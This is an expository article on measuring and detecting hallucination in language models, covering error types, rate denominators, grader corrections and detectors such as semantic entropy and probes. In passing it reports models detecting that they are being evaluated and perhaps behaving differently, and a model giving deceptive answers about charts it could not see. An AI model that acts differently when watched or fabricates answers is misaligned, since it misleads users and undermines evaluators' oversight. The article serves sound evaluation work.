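# Error testing, documentation and external audits as safeguards against hallucination in deployed language models

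## What hallucination is and what testing, documentation and audits are meant to do

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as sound but that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations of the text so far. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals now work with drafts from these models, and a false sentence in a draft reads as smoothly as a true one. Three safeguards recur in proposals for containing the problem: testing for errors for as long as the system is in use, documenting the results, and having outsiders check.

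### Types of error

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. Suppose, to invent a case, that a woman of 58 sees her doctor in October about tiredness. The scribe has the recording of the visit and can also draw on her medical record. Its draft runs:

> 58-year-old woman with tiredness. Takes lisinopril, a diuretic, and metformin. Never smoked. Haemoglobin low (hospital letter, March).

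| In the conversation | In the draft note | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient says she takes lisinopril, which she calls a water tablet | Takes lisinopril, a diuretic | Factual error |
| Nobody mentions smoking | Never smoked | Unsupported statement |
| The doctor reads out a low haemoglobin from September's blood test | Haemoglobin low (hospital letter, March) | True statement, wrong source |
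| The patient says a specialist stopped her metformin in June | Takes metformin | Outdated statement |
| The patient says penicillin once gave her a rash | Nothing | Omission |

Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, but it is an ACE inhibitor, not a diuretic (a "water tablet"). The draft repeats the patient's mistake, so the line is false even though the recording supports it. This is a factual error, meaning a statement that is false about the world, whatever the model's source contains. "Never smoked" is true, but nobody in the room brought it up. The statement is therefore unsupported, and a reader of the note cannot tell that it is right only by chance. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, applies nearly the same test. It counts as hallucination any clinical information that is neither in the reference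 text nor entailed by it. Including entailment allows for fair inference, so "Takes medication for blood pressure" would not count as a hallucination even if nobody used those words.

A model may correctly report that a patient's haemoglobin is low but cite a March letter about her knee. In their study of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source for a key proposition but misinterprets the source or chooses one that does not apply. They call an answer ungrounded if it gives no citation for such a proposition. *AI on Trial*, an article on the same work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests that a misgrounded answer may do more harm than an invented case. Anyone who checks only that the cited source exists will miss the error.

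Metformin was on last year's medication list and was correct then. The same problem arises in law whenever a court overrules itself. In 2024, one research tool gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, two years after the US Supreme Court had discarded it. The metformin line is wrong when judged against the recording, but the medication list supports it, so the verdict depends on which reference one picks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If it answers that he is fictional and has no address, the answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it is a hallucination depends on which of the two the model was supposed to follow.

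The missing penicillin rash differs from all of these because the note contains nothing false. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out, and it should be counted separately from hallucination. Deciding what is relevant takes judgement, since a note doesn't need to include small talk. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions* limits the term to information necessary for safe and effective care. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, observes that omissions can be harder to spot than wrong insertions because nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing.

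Real errors often fall under several of these headings at once. Kuhn describes drafts that turn a denied symptom into a present one, a doctor's question into the patient's report, or family history into the patient's own. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a spouse's transplant status appearing in the patient's history, which is both false and unsupported. Classifications also differ. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories. It groups false and outdated facts together, gives bad citations their own category, and includes unsafe recommendations and failures to follow instructions, which many people would not call hallucination. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education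 and healthcare*, find no consensus on a working definition and conclude that this makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucination is.

### Why models make these errors, and what retrieval changes

Part of the explanation is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They relate generating a valid statement to an easier task, sorting valid statements from erroneous ones:

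error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among the plausible ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For something like a birthday, both corrections are small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the sorting error is large, since no pattern in language reveals the date. In a simplified setting, the same reasoning implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. The problem does not arise for spelling and grammar, which do follow patterns.

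Later training removes many such errors, but the way developers score models works against this. Most benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while an abstention earns zero. Developers who select models on these scores end up favouring models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds a third problem: much post-training optimises for responses that human raters reward, and raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

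Researchers dispute whether the error rate could ever reach zero. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, reply that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build by connecting a database of answers to a calculator and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether abstaining counts as an error. A scribe that abstained would leave a blank after "smoking", which most doctors would probably prefer to a guess.

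Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. It reduces hallucination because it gives the model facts that appeared only once in the training text, or never. But every step can still fail. The search may miss the right document, or return one that looks relevant but does not apply, like last year's medication list. The model may contradict or miscount what the document contains. When the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on ordinary benchmark scores still tends to guess, and some questions have no findable answer. The document can also be wrong. A scribe writes from a transcript that speech recognition produces from whatever the microphone picked up, and Kuhn traces how a word lost early in that sequence can stay missing from the finished note.

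### Ground truth and the terms of detection

To measure how often a system hallucinates, someone must first decide which statements are hallucinations. Ground truth is the set of labels, usually from experts, used to judge an output or a detector. A detector is anything that flags suspect statements, whether a program or a doctor reading a draft. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) treat fidelity to ground truth as what keeps a machine-written summary from endangering patients.

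A model grader is a language model that judges the output of a language model. It can be the detector under test, or it can replace the experts who supply the labels. The second use needs care because the grader's mistakes become part of the ground truth and are no longer counted as mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that model graders may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

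Take an invented batch of 1,000 statements from draft notes, of which experts label 50 as hallucinations. A detector goes through all of them, and every statement lands in one of four cells:

| | Hallucination, by ground truth | Sound, by ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 40 (caught) | 95 (false alarm) |
| Detector does not flag it | 10 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) |

Prevalence is the share of statements that are hallucinations, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound statements that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

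Seven in ten of the detector's flags are false alarms, despite its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because sound statements far outnumber hallucinated ones. If the scribe improves until only 1% of its statements are hallucinations, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 8 real errors and 99 sound statements per thousand, and precision drops to about 7%. Precision therefore depends on how often the scribe hallucinates as well as on the detector, so a figure from one hospital may not carry over to the next. Counting whole notes instead of statements would also change all of these numbers. The table has no cell for the penicillin rash because a detector that checks the note line by line cannot flag a missing line.

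### The three safeguards

Continuous error testing means measuring a system's errors repeatedly while people are using it, as well as before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, explain why tests before release are not enough. These tests mostly take place in controlled settings unlike real use, and the same input can produce different outputs. Models have also sometimes detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Another problem is drift, a change over time in the model, its sources or its users' requests that alters the error rate. For example, an AI scribe that did well in a quiet consulting room may do worse once a clinic brings in interpreters.

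Documentation is the written record of those tests. Its best-known form is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and known limits. A record makes the results useful to people who didn't run the tests. A hospital choosing a scribe can check whether the tests covered patients and visits like its own, and later testers can see what has changed. But the hospital still has to trust the developer to report the tests accurately.

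An external audit is a check against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor sells the system and is free to report what it finds. It examines the evidence behind the system's documentation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) grants that a company's internal audits improve its products, but notes that the public and other outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which developers have access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have neither. That paper covers only companies that build the most advanced models, not those that merely deploy them, a group that will include many sellers of scribes and legal tools. Its case for audits therefore applies only partly to professional tools, and it accepts that particular high-risk settings need their own assessments.

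Testing, documentation and audits depend on one another. An auditor has to start from scratch if the developer kept no test records, and documentation that isn't based on tests is only promotional. Audits also give developers a reason to test honestly, because someone may check their work.

People use the word "audit" loosely, and several related activities gain credibility from being called audits. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, and anyone can run one, including the seller. A certificate states that a system met a standard. An audit may produce one, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that it should stay valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. In-house monitoring is testing by the company that builds or runs the system; it can be continuous and very well informed, but it is not independent. Some researchers use the word "audit" more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party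 Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps it for checks of the technology and uses "assurance" for checks of technology and process together. The term "assurance" is meant to stress steady improvement, whereas "audit" often suggests punishment after the fact.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, base their approach to audits on aviation. Audits there require independent auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. In the case of the invented note, an auditor who examined only the language model would learn nothing about the microphone or the step that fetched last year's medication list.

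### The argument in six premises

The case for the safeguards is an argument that if developers and users adopt them, fewer hallucinations will reach patients, clients and courts. It needs six premises:

1. People can define errors and count them, so that two competent reviewers with the same note and recording arrive at roughly the same number.
2. Programs or people can find the errors in ordinary use, without so many false alarms that everyone stops looking.
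3. Testing keeps pace with changes in the model, its sources and its users.
4. The record lets people who did not run the tests judge the system.
5. Outsiders can check that record against the system itself.
6. Findings lead to correction.

The argument needs every premise to hold. If reviewers cannot agree whether the metformin line is an error, given that the medication list supports it, a careful record and an honest auditor will only confirm a number that means little. Even if everyone agrees about the line, the detector flags it and the auditor reports it, the next patient's note will have the same error if the vendor keeps feeding old medication lists to the scribe. Partial failures also compound. If testing finds 80% of errors and the vendor fixes half of those, only 40% of the errors go away.

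Testing has some benefit even without publication or outside checks. For example, a hospital that finds and fixes its AI scribe's errors still protects its patients. Publication and outside checks matter most to those who must rely on a system they cannot test themselves, such as a small practice, a client or a judge.

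## How a hallucination rate is defined and estimated

Two reviewers who agree on every error in a batch of outputs can still report different hallucination rates if they use different denominators. If a model is asked 100 factual questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10% when all questions are counted and about 14% when only the 70 it answered are counted.

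| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Attempted answers | 10 of 70 | 14% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10 of 40 | 25% |

The 10% is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. The 14% is the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which matters more to a person who already has an answer. The 25% is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. This last measure gives odd results for good models, since one that gets 95 questions right, gets 5 wrong and never declines has a rate of 100%.

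The choice of denominator can change how far apart two models look. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined about half. Its predecessor, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, with 24% right, but it got 75% wrong and declined almost none. As a share of all questions, the hallucination rates are 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. They are 54% and 76% of attempted questions, and 33% and 99% of questions not answered correctly.

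Hallucination rates are often published without their denominator. According to Developments Today's *A stronger model with an old problem still attached*, GPT-5.5 had an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, and also led that benchmark on accuracy. The two results are easy to reconcile if the 86% is a share of the questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. A reader who took it as a share of all answers would badly misjudge how often the model is wrong.

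### Claims, responses and severity

Longer outputs raise the further problem of what to count. A note or a legal memo contains many claims, and if each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an output with k claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI scribe gets 2% of statements wrong and each note has 20 statements, about a third of its notes will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, since one misheard word can make several statements wrong, so fewer notes are affected. Vendors will usually prefer the 2% figure, but doctors sign whole notes, so the per-note rate is more relevant to them.

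A rate that counts all errors equally treats a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong day of the week. One remedy is to weight errors by severity. Suppose that in a hundred notes, scribe A makes 2 major and 3 minor errors, and scribe B makes 15 minor ones. If a major error counts ten times as much as a minor one, A scores 23 and B scores 15, so B is better despite making three times as many errors. If a major error counts only three times as much, A scores 9 and is better. The weights are a judgement about harm, and a weighted score is no longer a proportion, so it is most useful alongside the raw counts.

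### OpenAI's measurement on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's August 2025 test of GPT-5 used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations instead of exam questions. A model grader with web access extracted factual claims from the answers and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI describes the steps most fully for a companion test on public prompts. In that test, the model o3 lists all the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the response, look them up with a browsing tool, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

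On the ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Only the claim rate includes minor errors, so the two columns differ in severity as well as unit. If errors were independent, a 4.5% claim error rate with about 7.5 claims per response would put at least one error in roughly 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, but only 4.8% had a major error. Most of the errors must have been minor, concentrated in a few responses, or both. The count of correct claims helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by saying less, and gpt-5-main did make somewhat fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

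To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge whether the claims the grader had extracted were correct. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and took this as a reason to trust the grader. That is plausible, since looking up claims is tedious and people miss things. But OpenAI was judging disagreements about a grader it had built. The check also could not reveal claims that the grader had skipped, because people saw only the claims it had extracted.

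Other prompts give very different rates. Weights & Biases lists claim-level rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 on the public prompts, which ask for detailed answers on a topic or for biographies of notable people. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* cites 1.4% from the company Vectara, which measures grounded hallucination by checking output against a supplied text rather than facts about the world. On SimpleQA without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions incorrectly. Published rates for GPT-5 thus run from under 1% to 40%, and all of them may be accurate because they come from different tests.

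### How the measure changed

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, kept the representative prompts and both units. It also sorted the prompts by topic and reported a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions and financial and tax questions. The overall results appeared in charts, which AIgazine, a minor news site, read as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If that reading is right, the sub-1% figure for legal questions is presumably a rate per claim and not a lawyer's chance of receiving a flawed answer. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying Mashable's coverage, put the same model's average at 10.9%, apparently without browsing, and gave no unit.

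The older model's figures also changed. In August, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. In December, by AIgazine's account, the figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per response rose by about half, which is hard to explain by a change in the model alone. The prompts, the grader or the way of splitting text into claims had probably changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that its safety benchmark scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. The same caution seems right for hallucination rates.

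In 2026 OpenAI switched to a different population of prompts. It tested GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. These are all relative changes and don't reveal the actual error rates, since a halved rate could be a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

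The gap between per-claim and per-response improvement widened with the next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. (Taken literally, a 23% rise in correctness is possible only if fewer than about 81% of the old claims were correct, so OpenAI may mean 23% fewer errors.) Suppose a model makes 10 claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong, so that 65% of its responses contain an error. If its per-claim error rate drops by 23%, to 7.7%, but it now averages 12.5 claims, 63% of its responses still contain an error, and a user who needs the whole answer to be right gains very little.

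OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still used conversations that users had flagged. It added a count of how often the model repeats the exact error a user reported, and it warned that the absolute rates should not be read as rates in production. Flagged cases show whether a new model fixes mistakes that bothered people, but they cannot show how common hallucination is, because users flag only the errors they notice. Prompts also enter the set because an earlier model failed on them, so a new model that was no better overall, but failed on different prompts, could look like an improvement.

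A representative estimate seems technically feasible. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labelled the results for disallowed content. It forecast, for example, about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. Factual claims are harder to label than harassment, but OpenAI was already labelling them on representative traffic in 2025.

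### What a small sample can show

Even with a clear unit and a perfect checker, a sample gives only an estimate. Suppose a clinic checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no hallucinations. If the true rate were p, the chance of getting 300 clean notes would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after n clean outputs is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

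When a sample does contain errors, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data. Say a practice checks 50 notes and finds errors in 3, or 6%. The usual textbook formula gives an interval from about −1% to 13%, and a negative rate is impossible. A common repair is to add two imaginary errors and two imaginary clean notes before calculating, which makes 5 out of 54, or 9.3%. The interval is then

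0.093 ± 1.96 × √(0.093 × 0.907 / 54)

which runs from about 1.5% to 17%. A vendor who advertises 3% and a critic who suspects 12% could both point to this sample. Comparisons need much more data. To have an 80% chance of telling a scribe with a 1% rate from one with a 2% rate, a tester needs roughly 2,300 notes from each.

These calculations assume that the checked items are independent, but claims from the same note are not. If a tester checks 300 claims from 40 notes, and errors within a note have a moderate correlation of 0.2, the sample is as informative as about 130 independent claims. If the tester finds no errors, the upper limit is then 2.3% rather than 1%.

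### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so testers often use a model grader and report the share it flags. That share mixes real errors with false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for medical screening tests:

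true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.4% of a scribe's statements, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 2%. In a thousand statements, the grader catches 16 of the 20 hallucinations and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound statements. The raw rate is therefore almost six times the corrected rate, and 98 of the 114 flags are wrong.

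The corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If specificity is 89% rather than 90%, the same 11.4% gives 0.004 / 0.69, or 0.6%. At 91% it gives 3.4%, and at 88% it gives a negative number. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%. When errors are rare, nearly all the graded statements are sound, so a small change in the share of sound statements wrongly flagged is large relative to the true error rate. Estimating a specificity near 90% to within one percentage point requires labeling about 3,500 sound statements by hand.

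Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to language models and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from the calibration set, the human-labelled outputs used to measure the grader. (They treat "correct" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.) In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, whereas the corrected interval did about 95% of the time. But the corrected interval can be very wide. With 1,000 statements and 200 calibration items, 100 of them hallucinations, their formula gives the scribe's 2% estimate a margin of almost 9 percentage points either way.

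If people are labelling outputs anyway, they could estimate the rate directly from those labels. With 200 human labels on randomly chosen statements, the scribe's 2% rate would have a margin of about 2 points, far better than the grader with its correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise, assuming that the grader can judge an unlimited number of outputs for free. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their condition implies that the correction is more precise only if the true error rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the lower limit falls to about 1%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Graders are improving, but for a professional tool that seldom hallucinates,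 a modest random sample checked by people is hard to beat.

An advantage of the correction is that it stays unbiased when the error rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a scribe gets worse over the winter, for example, the old calibration still works. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference, an alternative method that adjusts the raw score by the average gap between human and grader labels, becomes biased in that situation.

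A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ from one model's answers to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers calibrate a grader on one model's answers and reuse the result for another's. It measures grader quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and is also the denominator of the correction. A grader with a J of 1 is perfect, and one with a J of 0 is no better than chance. The correction multiplies any mismatch in calibration by 1/J, so the resulting error is larger when the grader is weak. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In the worst case, reusing the calibration led to a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison.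 The study also found that a refined form of prediction-powered inference, calibrated on each model's own answers, held up better with weak graders. The better method therefore depends on whether the error rate or the grader's behaviour has changed, and a tester needs new human labels to find out.

OpenAI's 75% agreement figure cannot go into the formula because it combines sensitivity and specificity. It probably does not describe ordinary traffic either. The grader found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If it disagreed with people on 25% of a random sample of such claims, people must have rejected at least 12% of the sample that the grader accepted. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the grader catches more errors than people do, so the sample used to measure agreement probably contained an unusually high share of doubtful claims. For gpt-5-thinking, a flagged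 share of 4.5% would mean a true rate of 9% if the grader missed half the errors and raised no false alarms, but about 2% if it caught every error and half its flags were wrong.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A scoring rule also affects the models themselves, since a test that never rewards "I don't know" favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why hallucination persists through later training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had explained only why a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give abstentions no credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests would not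 help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3) and 9 at t = 0.9. Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0.

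The model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong and 30 declined can be compared with a rival that has the same results on the first 70 questions but guesses on the other 30 and gets 3 of them right. The rival has higher accuracy, 63 to 60, but scores lower at t = 0.5 (26 to 50) and at t = 0.75 (−48 to 30). On SimpleQA, o4-mini likewise leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy but trails it by 47 at t = 0.5. These calculations only rescore answers that the models gave under the old rules. A model told of the penalty might decline more often, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in advance.

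The same SimpleQA results also suggest that a developer can train a more cautious model without waiting for the field to change its tests, since OpenAI cut the small model's wrong answers from 75% to 26% while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. However, GPT-5.5's 86% on AA-Omniscience suggests that a later flagship still guessed at most of what it did not know. This is consistent with continued pressure to guess, although a single benchmark figure cannot show the cause.

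Instructions can also push a model into guessing. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about charts after removing the images. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, the model gave a deceptive response, such as an answer about a chart it could not see, 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor. With looser format rules, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI partly attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over abstaining. A form with a compulsory field for smoking status could plausibly have the same effect on an AI medical scribe, and a better benchmark would not remove the requirement to fill in the field.

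Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't capture how bad an error is, and it fits poorly with long answers that are partly wrong. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake causes, but that harm differs between a drug dose and a trivia answer, and they consider it impractical to tailor the penalty to every use. They settle for openly stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A hospital or law firm testing its own tool has an easier task, because it knows roughly how much harm a wrong answer would do and can set the threshold accordingly.

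## How automatic hallucination detectors work

Automatic detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some compare a model's answers with one another, some read signals from inside the model, and the rest compare an answer with a supplied document, search results or a database. Even a well-built detector will miss an error that doesn't show up in its evidence. Most detectors output a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which an answer is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also causes more false alarms.

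### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model picks each word partly at random, so its wording changes when someone asks the same question again. If the meaning changes too, the model is probably guessing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call answers that are wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations".

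Their detector, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. It needs only a question that the tester can ask repeatedly, and it has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. A second language model judges the entailment.
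3. Calculate the entropy from p, the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

For ten answers, this gives:

| Sizes of the groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| Ten groups of 1 | −(10 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, uses this count-based formula and divides the result by its maximum, here 2.30, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The original method can also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.

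A model that gives the same answer ten times gets an entropy score of zero, whether the answer is true or false. *HalluScan* describes low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, which goes too far. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) more carefully describes it as consensus among the outputs. Farquhar and colleagues themselves exclude consistent errors, such as those learned from a common misconception in the training data. This is a serious gap for an AI scribe, because a misheard word in the transcript could produce the same mistake in every draft.

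Semantic entropy also scores the question, not the answer the user received. With groups of 8, 1 and 1, the score is 0.64 whether the user got the majority answer or one of the two outliers. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, instead tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the one delivered, so an outlier would score worse. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, includes both methods and a third, which asks the model how confident it is and needs much less computation. This last method works only if the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

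The grouping step can fail too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes dated a television service's launch to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The detector put these answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation, though whether the exact day matters depends on why someone is asking.

Longer texts take more work to check, because a model that rewrites a paragraph may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to each question. They then average the entropy across each claim's questions. A note with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 new answers, whose meanings would then have to be compared.

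### Signals inside the model

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity, one of the oldest detection scores, summarises the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.1. If one of them instead has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises to 1.9. The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces these probabilities. But a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways. A related method has the model label its own answer true or false and uses the probability of "False" as the score.

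Probes look further inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a probability of hallucination:

probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that run before the model writes its answer from probes that run afterwards. The first kind can stop a risky answer before the model starts writing it, but has only the question as input.

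Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes. To get training labels, they had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two counted as hallucinated. Every token took the label of its item. An item's score was that of its highest-scoring token, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong.

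Labelling is expensive, but the finished probe adds a negligible amount of computing to each answer. In one experiment, the system used the probe's scores to stop writing and output "I don't know" as soon as any token passed the threshold. However, the probe inherits its labeller's mistakes, and the labeller missed about a fifth of the errors that Obeso and colleagues planted in Wikipedia passages.

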